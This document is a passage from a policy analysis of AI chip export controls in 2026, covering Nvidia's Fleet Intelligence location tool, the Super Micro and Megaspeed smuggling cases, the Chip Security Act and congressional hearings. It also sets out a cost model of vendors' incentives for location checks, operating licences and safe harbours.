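Outside researchers have found likely chip diversion without using any of these tools. In September 2026, C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached Chinese users, drawing on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records (C4ADS, 2026). One was direct acquisition by universities and research institutes, which it examined for July 2025 to January 2026. Fleet Intelligence has not been publicly credited with exposing a diverted chip.

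### Effect on proposals for a mandate

When Huizenga and Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, its supporters said that the technology for location checks existed, but Nvidia had not publicly confirmed it. Seven months later Nvidia was offering such a check, which made it harder for the chip industry to argue that location checks were impractical. When the Semiconductor Industry Association questioned in March 2026 whether the bill's mechanisms were feasible, Nvidia, its largest member, was already preparing its own location check for general release.

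The association still had a point, because software that works for cooperative customers may fail against an owner who wants to deceive it. But lawmakers didn't have to accept that the industry was unable to provide a basic location check. In May 2026, Dorsey cited Nvidia's service as an argument for the bill.

There is less evidence that the tool held off a mandate. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, but the industry had opposed it before the tool existed, and lawmakers were still considering it for the annual defence bill. Its options for inspections and company attestations also predate the tool, appearing in the July 2025 draft. The tool may have had more influence on the administration, whose AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location features with industry, because officials could point to it as progress without writing a rule.

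A chipmaker can also make an optional tool compulsory by changing its terms, without any new engineering. Early in November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia could impose this requirement more easily than a smaller vendor could, because a cloud company that refused would have struggled to find comparable chips elsewhere.

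Despite Nvidia's tool, Foster told MIT Technology Review that month that he planned a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid operating licence before it could connect. Fleet Intelligence could not enforce such a licence, because its agent only reads data and cannot stop a chip from running.

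## Smuggling cases, Congress and Nvidia's change of position, 2026

Selling accelerators abroad became legally riskier for American companies in 2026. In March, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, one of Nvidia's main server partners, and a House committee approved the Chip Security Act a week later. By early December, Nvidia had made its previously optional location tool mandatory for some buyers, and senators were asking Jensen Huang what he had known about a customer in Singapore.

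### What a seller can be liable for

US export law imposes strict civil liability, so BIS can fine a company for shipping a controlled chip without the required licence, even for an honest mistake. The maximum civil fine is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

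Strict liability mainly concerns a company's own shipments. If Nvidia lawfully sells chips to a Malaysian company that later sends them to China, the Malaysian company has made the illegal shipment. Nvidia is generally liable only if it helped, or if it made the sale knowing that a violation would follow. But the regulations define knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more.

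In 2020 and 2021 the hard-drive maker Seagate sold Huawei more than seven million drives, worth about $1.1 billion. BIS had by then begun requiring licences for some foreign-made goods produced with American technology, but Seagate wrongly thought the rule did not cover its drives. In April 2023 the company agreed to pay $300 million over five years, at the time the largest penalty BIS had imposed in a case of its own.

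Cadence, which makes chip-design software, supplied a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Some employees in China knew who the customer was and hid its identity by using a different name. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties.

Fines of this size would barely affect Nvidia. Its data-centre business was bringing in about $1.2 billion a day by late 2026, so Seagate's penalty would equal roughly six hours of revenue. Losing the right to export would be far worse. When BIS barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms maker ZTE in 2018, ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks. US officials would be very reluctant to do anything similar to the largest American chipmaker, but its executives also have to consider their personal risk of prosecution.

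Securities law creates a separate risk, because regulators and shareholders can sue a company that knowingly or recklessly misleads investors about something that matters to them. A chipmaker that publicly says it has seen no evidence of diversion therefore needs to be sure that its own inspectors haven't reported any. The sums at stake can be much larger than export fines. If a company worth $4 trillion lost 1% of its value when the truth came out, its shareholders would lose $40 billion, though settlements usually recover only a small part of such losses.

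### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro, including its co-founder, with conspiring to break export law. The prosecutors allege the three sold servers containing Nvidia GPUs to a company in Southeast Asia, knowing the servers would go on to China. They put total sales to that company at about $2.5 billion, and say servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

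The indictment also alleges that the group filled a warehouse with non-working dummy servers to deceive inspectors after the real ones had left. If so, counting the machines would not have exposed the fraud, but requesting a signed reply from each GPU would have, because a dummy has no key to sign with.

These are accusations, and the March indictment charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. Even so, the case weakened the argument that chipmakers could rely on well-known American partners to check their buyers. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had also given the Chip Security Act new urgency.

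### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, bought large numbers of Nvidia's accelerators. In October 2025, news outlets reported that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls, and that police in Singapore had opened an inquiry. Megaspeed said it complied with the law. No authority has publicly found that it diverted chips.

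Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told senators in December 2026 that concerns from inspections had led to the decision (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

Hiding boxes from an inspector is a clear warning sign to the seller. Under the broad definition of knowledge, continuing to supply Megaspeed would have been dangerous for Nvidia, so ending sales was prudent. The concealment doesn't establish what Nvidia knew when it made the earlier sales. It also doesn't show that any chips went to China, since a company might hide equipment for other reasons.

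Huang said on 17 May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, weeks before Nvidia cut Megaspeed off. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and added that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. An honest but mistaken belief would be a defence to a charge of deliberate fraud, though investigators could still ask whether he had ignored evidence.

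Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, might have shown sooner which of Megaspeed's GPUs were running where they were supposed to be. It could not have located a chip that was still in its box, because a chip cannot respond without power.

### The committee's version of the Chip Security Act

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga, gave the vote as 42 to 0. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote, and the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) gave no figures. The 42 to 0 count is probably right, because an exact tally normally comes from a roll call. Committees often approve a bill by voice and then hold a recorded vote, which would explain both reports.

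The new text was less strict on chipmakers than the May 2025 bill. In June Huizenga loosened two of the main duties again in a version he offered as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable | The same, as far as the Commerce Department's own study recommends |
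| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | A rule must require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | A rule may require such reports |
| Stronger features later | Department must require any it finds appropriate | Department may require them | Department may require them |

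The committee text no longer required location verification. Chipmakers and their customers could instead use on-site inspections, with the Commerce Department deciding which methods were acceptable. *Action Alert* (2026), by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that the text protected chips' functionality and excluded chips exported for purposes other than AI. Huizenga's June amendment keeps the July 2025 draft's clause on kill switches and geofencing.

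The committee text made the reporting duty stricter in one respect. Under the original bill, a company had to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong. The committee text would also require it to report a chip that failed to confirm its status, once the company had had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. If 2% of a million exported chips stopped confirming their status and did not resume, companies would have to report 20,000 chips, most of them probably broken, in storage or offline. BIS would need a way to sort these reports, but a smuggler could no longer rely on a chipmaker to ignore missing chips.

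Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which a company could anticipate and so move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The alleged dummy servers make this a serious objection. The department could address it by requiring unannounced visits, which the word "periodic" does not rule out, or by requiring inspectors to check each chip's signature.

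Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also complains about the deadlines. The June amendment gives the department 210 days to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finalize them. If the president had signed it on 20 December 2026, the report would be due on 18 July 2027, the proposed rules on 16 September and the final rules on 20 December. This schedule is slow for someone who expects AI to advance very quickly, but it leaves officials only 95 days between the proposed and final rules to consider comments from an industry that has called the mechanisms unworkable. Stronger features could take until the end of 2030.

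The amendment also lets the department set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could require signal timing from small neoclouds in Southeast Asia but accept signed inventories from American hyperscalers.

For chipmakers, the enforcement clauses matter as much as the choice of mechanism. The original bill in Congress let the department demand records of chips' locations and users only from companies with export licences or similar authorisations. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding an exported chip, so a chipmaker could have to help trace GPUs that a server maker had exported. The amendment also treats any violation as a breach of the main export control statute, with the penalties described above. A chipmaker that exported a chip without the required mechanism could therefore be fined even if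 no one smuggled it.

The department could waive the requirements only after finding that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its existing powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, so a chipmaker losing foreign customers could not count on quick relief.

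### The argument over feasibility

Three weeks before the committee vote, John Neuffer made the industry's best-known objection, warning about "potentially infeasible" mechanisms. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), he also called the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven".

Neuffer's statement fits the 2025 bill better than the text the committee approved, because a company could satisfy the later text through inspections, without adding anything to the chip. The new text only partly met industry groups' other practical objections. Some data centres have no internet connection, so their chips cannot respond to timing requests. A demonstration under controlled conditions also does not show that a method works on millions of chips whose owners want to defeat it. The groups wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology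 to test the methods before Congress required any of them.

Supporters answered with evidence that smuggling was growing and existing enforcement could not keep up. FDD Action cited a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. It also cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Reports linking Nvidia's best chips to a Chinese competitor of American AI companies damaged its standing in Congress, whether or not it could have prevented the smuggling.

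In June six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes their prediction of "increased sales, faster export approvals" and access to new markets. The six are tracking firms that would gain customers from a mandate, so their support is weak evidence of what chipmakers would gain. Whether their prediction comes true also depends on the government, because Huizenga's amendment, like the original bill, does not require officials to loosen any export rules.

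The September study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described earlier, is better evidence. Its results favour signal timing over inspections. This supports the bill's aim but also shows a weakness in the bill, which companies could satisfy with inspections alone.

Bill Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in his private talks with Nvidia, the company's representatives responded with words to the effect of "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of his November interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

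The account rests on one person who wants the bill to pass, with nothing in writing and no confirmation from Nvidia. It is plausible, since Nvidia was by then offering software that could estimate which country a GPU was in. But it contradicts Neuffer less directly than it seems to, because Nvidia's engineers could think a location check was easy to build and still doubt that it would stop a determined smuggler.

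### The defence bill

Supporters tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July senators reportedly put it in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in exports of AI chips to China, and a bill on chipmaking equipment. According to *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), a reposted news item, the technology industry opposed all three bills and the administration had taken no public position on any of them. Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill, for reasons unrelated to chips.

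Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations over the Chip Security Act were continuing and that the final text was due in December. Until then, Nvidia had to plan both for a law that might give it a year to comply and for the possibility that no law would pass.

Congress was also considering ways to make existing law easier to enforce. In May the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). As introduced, the bill offered them 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, or $30 million to $90 million in a case the size of Seagate's. With rewards that large, a chipmaker would have to assume that any salesperson who saw a suspicious order might report it.

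### Huang's absence and the November programme

Huang resigned in the second week of November 2026 amid reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence; he says he never gave her confidential information. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

On 17 November Nvidia announced a permanent board committee to oversee national security and export controls. Director Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and two other directors are members. It must meet at least quarterly and will hire independent experts. The company's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive. This makes it harder for management to withhold a worrying inspection report from the board, or for directors to claim later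 that they were not told.

Huang was back as chief executive by the end of the month. President Trump had at first called publicly for Apple's Tim Cook to replace him. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump then telephoned Huang twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials give Nvidia's board assurances about Huang's return. The strongest pressure on Nvidia was coming from Congress, since the White House was not demanding a change of leadership.

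On 30 November, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Nvidia also promised to continue inspecting customers' sites after delivery and to appoint a chief compliance officer reporting to both the chief executive and the board. A new vice president for global intelligence would lead a team of former government officials.

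The hearing probably influenced the timing, but Nvidia had started to change its policy before Huang resigned, reportedly by making the tool a condition of official partnership in Southeast Asia. The remote-access rule of 16 November then gave suppliers another reason to watch foreign neoclouds closely.

The new requirement would have covered a company like Megaspeed, but not the Florida company that prosecutors say acted as a front for smuggling A100s, because that company was American and did not claim to rent out GPUs. It also exempts American neoclouds with data centres abroad. The sentence announcing it gives no start date and doesn't mention chips that customers already own. It also doesn't specify whether Nvidia will stop supplying a neocloud whose chips stop reporting, which is the penalty a dishonest customer would fear most.

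Nvidia has accepted some duties to check its customers, but not a way to control their chips. The table shows its position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|
| Identity and location checks on non-US neoclouds | Required through Fleet Intelligence |
| The same checks on American neoclouds, hyperscalers and other buyers | No general requirement |
| Inspections of customers' sites after delivery | Will continue |
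| Licences for giving Chinese companies remote access | Applies the rule worldwide and supports putting it into law |
| Limits on which chips may go to China, and how many | Leaves them to Congress and the administration |
| Chip Security Act | No public endorsement; offers to work with Congress on smuggling |
| Operating licences, geofencing and limits on linking chips | No commitment |
| Kill switches | Rejected in August 2025, with no change since |

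A year after lobbying hard against the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia publicly acknowledged that Congress could set export quotas, saying it had confidence in Congress to decide "which chips can be exported to countries of concern and in what quantities". This is a larger concession than it looks, but Nvidia also asked that the limits adapt as technology advances, which would let it sell China better chips over time.

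### The Senate hearing

House lawmakers questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Republicans were as critical as Democrats. The chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

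Huang now acknowledged the smuggling, telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." As late as October, Nvidia had described diversion as insignificant. The admission makes it harder for Nvidia to oppose location checks by arguing that they would find little. It also means Nvidia can no longer plausibly treat diversion as a remote possibility when it assesses a risky buyer.

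He was more careful about the company's own conduct. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, said that, as far as he believed, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. This denial is narrower than the law, under which a seller can be liable without believing that a customer is a smuggler, if it was aware of a high probability of smuggling and sold anyway. Huang's wording is not evidence that Nvidia did this, and a lawyer would advise any witness to speak only about his own beliefs. But an investigator looking into Megaspeed would still ask what Nvidia's staff had seen by the date of each sale.

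Warren also asked whether Nvidia had accurately described the risk of Chinese military use in its export licence applications. Huang said the company had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That is a prediction, and a company does not break the law by making a wrong prediction in good faith. Knowingly giving BIS false facts in an application would be a separate violation, even if every chip went where the licence allowed.

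Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a stronger claim than Nvidia had made when it released the tool as a way to keep GPUs running. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government. His written statement did not endorse the Chip Security Act, extend the new requirement to other customers or mention disabling chips.

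Senators were not satisfied. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents, and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas of its board members. The reports from Nvidia's site visits, if investigators obtain them, could support Huang's account or show that staff had warned of diversion before sales stopped. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the export licences, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

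## Policies that could change what chipmakers gain or lose

A governance feature can increase a chipmaker's foreign sales by making export licenses easier to get, but it can reduce sales if buyers distrust it. A simple model compares these effects with the cost of building the feature.

### An illustrative model

Let *S* be a vendor's yearly foreign sales of accelerators and *m* the share of each sale left after the cost of making the chips. A feature costs *C* to add. Easier licensing raises foreign sales by a share *g*, and distrust lowers them by a share *d*. The vendor gains when

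*g* > *d* + *C* / (*S* × *m*).

Take *S* = $40 billion, *m* = 70% and *C* = $50 million. These are round numbers for illustration and don't come from any company's accounts. The cost term is then

$50 million / $28 billion ≈ 0.18%.

If a feature cost $50 million, a vendor that lost 1% of its foreign sales to distrust would still come out ahead as long as easier licensing added 1.2%. The outcome therefore depends mainly on trust and licensing, especially for a location check, which IAPS expected to cost less than $1 million over several years. Cost matters more for features that need new silicon. If one cost $1 billion, the vendor would need 3.6% more foreign sales to recover the money in one year, or 0.9% more each year to recover it over four.

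The model leaves out sales of chips that are later smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth about $11 billion, and vendors or their partners presumably received the normal price when they first sold them. A check that stopped the smuggling would cost vendors that revenue unless they could sell the chips to someone else, which they can do while accelerators are scarce. If supply exceeded demand, a vendor would have a reason to prefer a weak check.

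Penalties add another term. If *P* is the amount by which a feature reduces expected penalties (the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size), the vendor gains when

*g* + *P* / (*S* × *m*) > *d* + *C* / (*S* × *m*).

Suppose a feature cut the yearly chance of a $300 million fine, like Seagate's, from 10% to 5%. *P* would be $15 million, which adds only 0.05% to the left side. An export ban would matter much more, because three months without foreign sales would cost this vendor $7 billion in profit. The same cut in the chance of such a ban would add 1.25%. *P* can also be negative, because location records make it harder for a vendor to plead ignorance.

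### One vendor or all of them

Some customers who distrust a feature would switch to another American vendor, while others would buy from a foreign supplier or do without. If a vendor that added the feature alone would lose 2% of its foreign sales to American rivals and 1% to foreign ones, it would need *g* to exceed 3.18%. If a rule required the feature from every American vendor, customers could not avoid it by switching between them, and the threshold would fall to about 1.18%.

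The rule would not reduce a vendor's loss of sales to foreign rivals, and might increase it. If a quarter of the customers who would have moved to an American rival went to Huawei instead, that loss would rise from 1% to 1.5%. A common rule would also remove part of *g*, because a vendor could no longer take sales from American competitors that were slower to qualify for easier licences.

Once the law requires a feature for export, a vendor that refused to include it would lose all the foreign sales the law covers, so it would almost certainly comply. The model then mainly predicts whether the vendor will lobby for or against the law.

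### A uniform mandate

The Chip Security Act is the main proposal for binding every American designer at once. Research on enforcement supports its aim. CSET's *Export Controls* recommends using signal timing to check where chips are, backed by a few physical inspections. Relying on inspections alone would take far more staff than the government has. According to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, BIS has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

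Huizenga's June 2026 text would let the Commerce Department set different requirements for different companies. If the department accepted inspections from one vendor's customers but demanded signal timing from another's, some customers would again have a reason to switch vendors. The department could also add countries to the list of forbidden destinations, so a foreign buyer could not be sure that its country would stay off the list.

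The text would require the department to propose how the rules should work in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders. Without such guidance, an exporter collecting location records might have to break either American law or the law of its customer's country.

The main commercial objection is that chipmakers would lose business to foreign rivals, which a mandate cannot prevent. Industry groups also say the technology first needs to be "validated at a global deployment scale". The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because the same groups oppose the deployment that would validate it.

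Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already covers enough GPUs to show how often honest customers' chips fail to report. But enrolment was mostly optional until recently, so smugglers would not have enrolled. A mandate that began in a few countries would test the checks against people with a reason to cheat.

### Easier exports for chips that can prove their location

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed that BIS set different limits for the same chip depending on its security features. The proposal builds on an exception in the January 2025 diffusion rule that let a company in a partly restricted country import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga proposed cutting this limit to about 200 in places where smuggling was a concern, but keeping the higher limit for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

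Under the draft rule, a vendor could earn the certificate in either of two ways:

- from 60 days after publication, by letting the exporter and BIS regularly verify that the chip had not gone to a forbidden place;
- from ten months after publication, by making the chip much less useful for prohibited work, for instance through an operating licence that the issuer could revoke.

Either feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it. One certificate would cover every identical chip, but BIS could withdraw it if someone found a way around the feature.

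The extra sales could easily pay for a location check. Burga assumes a price of about $25,000 per chip, so the 1,500 chips between the two limits are worth $37.5 million a year for each buyer. At a 70% margin, a year's sales to two buyers who used the full allowance would cover the $50 million cost in the model.

However, this would have rewarded only a vendor that expected tighter controls anyway, because certified chips would have kept the existing limit while uncertified ones would have lost most of it. Burga notes that other versions could loosen controls overall, which would give vendors a real gain.

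BIS abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, so the idea would now have to be applied through another rule. One candidate is the November 2026 licence requirement for chips going to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. Burga's list of risky destinations already included the four Southeast Asian countries. BIS could waive the licence for non-American buyers whose chips passed regular location checks, which would help those buyers compete with the American companies that BIS already exempts.

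BIS has loosened export restrictions before for companies that met technical conditions. Under the diffusion rule, a foreign data-centre operator seeking a larger allowance had to be able to verify that its chips had stayed in the approved country, and BIS named signal timing as one way to do so. In 2016 BIS also exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Burga reports that all the major American cloud companies now offer and advertise services that meet this standard.

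The encryption exemption shows that companies will build a security feature to avoid export paperwork. It is weaker evidence about whether foreign buyers would trust a location check, because encryption protects the customer's own data, while a location check mainly serves the American government.

Slow licensing could also reduce *g*, because a promise of faster approval is worth little if BIS lacks the staff to process applications. Burga calls the agency chronically underfunded and understaffed, and would make vendors prove that their features work. CSET also cites reporting on staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS.

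A strict location test could also exclude honest customers. Burga wants location checks to focus on never clearing a chip that is in a forbidden place. In IAPS's trials, compliant chips often failed the speed-of-light standard. If BIS adopted that standard, vendors would need more servers close to their customers, or many sales would not qualify.

Burga would not offer these terms to China, because a determined state might defeat the features. China also might not respond to easier exports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that relaxed American rules did not appear to be slowing China's effort to build its own AI technology. Chipmakers are therefore most likely to gain in Southeast Asia, India and the Gulf.

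### Liability with a safe harbour

Under existing law, a vendor that monitors its customers may learn things that make it liable. A safe harbour would protect the vendor from penalties if a customer diverted chips, as long as the vendor had run approved checks, reported failures promptly and stopped supplying buyers who could not explain the failures. Congress could combine this with stricter liability for vendors that did not run the checks.

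Adding checks can raise or lower a vendor's expected legal losses, depending on whether the law offers a safe harbour. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a vendor without checks faces a 5% yearly chance of losing $2 billion through penalties and lost business. If it adds checks, its records might give prosecutors more evidence and raise the chance to 8%. Its expected loss would then rise by $60 million a year, slightly more than the cost of building the feature. With a safe harbour, the chance might instead fall to 1%, which would cut the expected loss by $80 million a year compared with having no checks.

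CALEA is the closest precedent for a safe harbour, since telephone companies that follow its industry standard meet their legal duty. Huizenga's text has no safe harbour for chipmakers. It also applies a section of export control law that exempts BIS's decisions from most of the court review federal agencies normally face, so a company that disagreed with BIS about what counted as compliance would have limited recourse.

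Vendors might do only the minimum needed to qualify for a safe harbour. If they helped write the standard, they could choose a check that honest customers would pass easily but smugglers could evade. A vendor that ignored an alarm would need to lose the protection, and BIS would need to update the standard as smugglers adapted.

### Public money and government purchasing

Paying vendors to add location checks would change little. Even if the government covered the full $50 million cost in the model, a vendor would still need *g* to exceed *d*. CALEA's reimbursement fund likewise covered engineering costs but not the loss of customers.

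Public money could help more with features that need new silicon, where the cost may reach several per cent. Huizenga's text would have the Commerce Department develop "incentives" for adoption and support research into better mechanisms, but it doesn't specify an amount or provide for reimbursement. Research grants avoid the political objection that taxpayers should not have to pay for Nvidia's engineering.

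The government could instead compensate vendors for lost sales. At *d* = 3%, that would cost $840 million a year in the model. Officials would have to decide which customers left because of the feature and which left because of price, politics or a better chip from Huawei, and vendors would have an incentive to blame the feature.

A federal agency could reward vendors with domestic sales by buying or renting only accelerators that support attestation and location checks. If this brought a vendor an extra $1 billion of business at a 70% margin, the $700 million profit would offset the loss of 2.5% of its foreign sales.

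If the government required location checks in the chips it buys, a vendor could supply it with one version and everyone else with another. Location checks are mostly software, so maintaining two versions would be cheap. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover the vendor's exported chips as well, and foreign buyers might then see the feature as something built for the American government. The Clipper chip is a discouraging precedent, because government purchases did not create a private market for it.

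### Open designs and outside testing

A foreign buyer who can't inspect a chip's firmware has to trust the vendor. If the vendor published the design of the root of trust and the location software, the buyer's own experts could look for hidden functions. This could reduce the sales the vendor loses to both American and foreign rivals, which no other domestic policy does directly.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) say that existing commercial designs may not be good enough because chipmakers rush to release products before their competitors, which leaves less time for security testing, and most buyers are poorly equipped to judge the result. The security components are also often closely tied to the rest of a company's design, so a government could not easily require other manufacturers to copy them. Aarne and Petrie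 consider open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra a better starting point but say these need more funding.

Publishing a chip's design and firmware would not remove every suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention two public American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have suspected the National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses. Buyers would also need to know that the factory had followed the published design and that the chip was running the published firmware. Even if they could confirm both, an American company would still hold the key that signs updates.

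Independent laboratories could help with the first two problems by testing chips bought at random. Vendors could help with the third by letting customers approve updates, but smugglers could then refuse them. Competing chipmakers already share a security design, Caliptra, but they adopted it to protect their own products and customers. Their adoption isn't evidence that a foreign buyer would accept a location check built on it.

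### Foster's plan for operating licences

Bill Foster's planned 2027 bill would require an advanced GPU to have a valid operating licence before connecting. According to Bot Mutiny, Foster expects recent events to put companies under political pressure to do "a very good job" of checking where their chips are.

The idea goes back to Foster's 2025 proposal to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The newer description could mean a milder restriction. An unlicensed chip that could not connect to other accelerators could still do small jobs, though it would be almost useless in a data centre if it could not join any network.

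Either version revives the dispute over kill switches, because whoever issues the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Nvidia responded to the Chip Security Act by objecting to kill switches while offering location software, but it could not respond to this bill the same way. The kill-switch clause in Huizenga's text would not help Nvidia either, because it only limits how officials may interpret the Chip Security Act, and Congress could require a kill switch in a new law.

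Licence length would determine much of the risk to customers. Suppose every chip renews on the last day of its licence, with renewals spread evenly through the period. If the issuer's servers failed for three days, 10% of chips on 30-day licences would stop, compared with 3.3% on 90-day licences. But a smuggled chip would keep working for an average of 45 days on the longer licence and only 15 on the shorter one. Early renewal would protect honest customers from a brief failure, but not from an issuer that refused to renew because of a sanctions dispute.

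Operating licences would also cost more than location checks, because a lock that a determined owner could not remove would need new silicon. Foster's plan therefore raises both *d* and *C* without clearly increasing *g* for vendors.

The bill could still influence vendors without passing, by making location checks look like the better option. Suppose location checks would cost a vendor 1% of its foreign sales and operating licences would cost 5%. If the chance of a licensing law is *p* without location checks and *q* with them, accepting the checks is worthwhile when

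5*p* > 1 + 4*q*.

A vendor that thought a licensing law had a 50% chance of passing would gain by accepting location checks if this reduced the chance below 37.5%. It would lose if Congress treated the checks as a first step and became more likely to require licences.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. Mascellino describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

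The accord described in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) does not appear to cover chip features. Its four layers of controls and audits are for the safety of frontier models. Nvidia develops models as well as chips, so an auditor could examine how it tests and secures its models without asking where its customers' GPUs are. Fleet Intelligence and Nvidia's site visits are part of a separate export compliance programme that Nvidia announced in November.

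The accord's audits could extend to that programme if they covered the misuse of a company's products as well as its models. An auditor might then check whether Nvidia followed up on chips that stopped reporting. Such a check would mainly affect expected penalties, because an auditor's written warning would be strong evidence of what the company knew. The accord leaves room for later legislation, but for now a company that broke it would mostly risk embarrassment.

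### What an international agreement would add

An American mandate leaves Chinese chipmakers free to sell accelerators without governance features. If China and the United States held their chipmakers to the same terms, a foreign buyer could not avoid the features by switching to Huawei. The remaining 1% loss to foreign suppliers in the earlier example would largely disappear, except for any loss from customers who bought fewer chips altogether.

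Neither the American nor the Chinese government would accept the duties unless they were reciprocal, so each country's inspectors would need access to the other's chip factories and data centres. Chipmakers might have to show foreign experts the designs of their security hardware, which they normally keep secret. They could limit what they reveal by putting the governance functions in a separate security processor, so that the experts would not need the design of the whole accelerator.

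Aarne and Petrie propose that rival countries either design the chip's security processor together or each supply one of their own. With two processors, the chip would work only if their outputs matched, so a hidden weakness in one would not be enough to defeat the rules. They suggest that security hardware might then add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%. For buyers, the risk of losing use of the chip matters as much as the cost. If a mismatch locks the chip, either country's government could disable it by making its processor give a wrong answer.

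Inspectors would also have to oversee production. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If someone had compromised *n* devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is about 63% for 1,000 devices but under 10% for 100. Sampling would therefore be good at exposing large-scale cheating and poor at finding a small number of altered chips. To make a compromised batch harder to target, they would also assign devices to customers at random, which would complicate vendors' deliveries.

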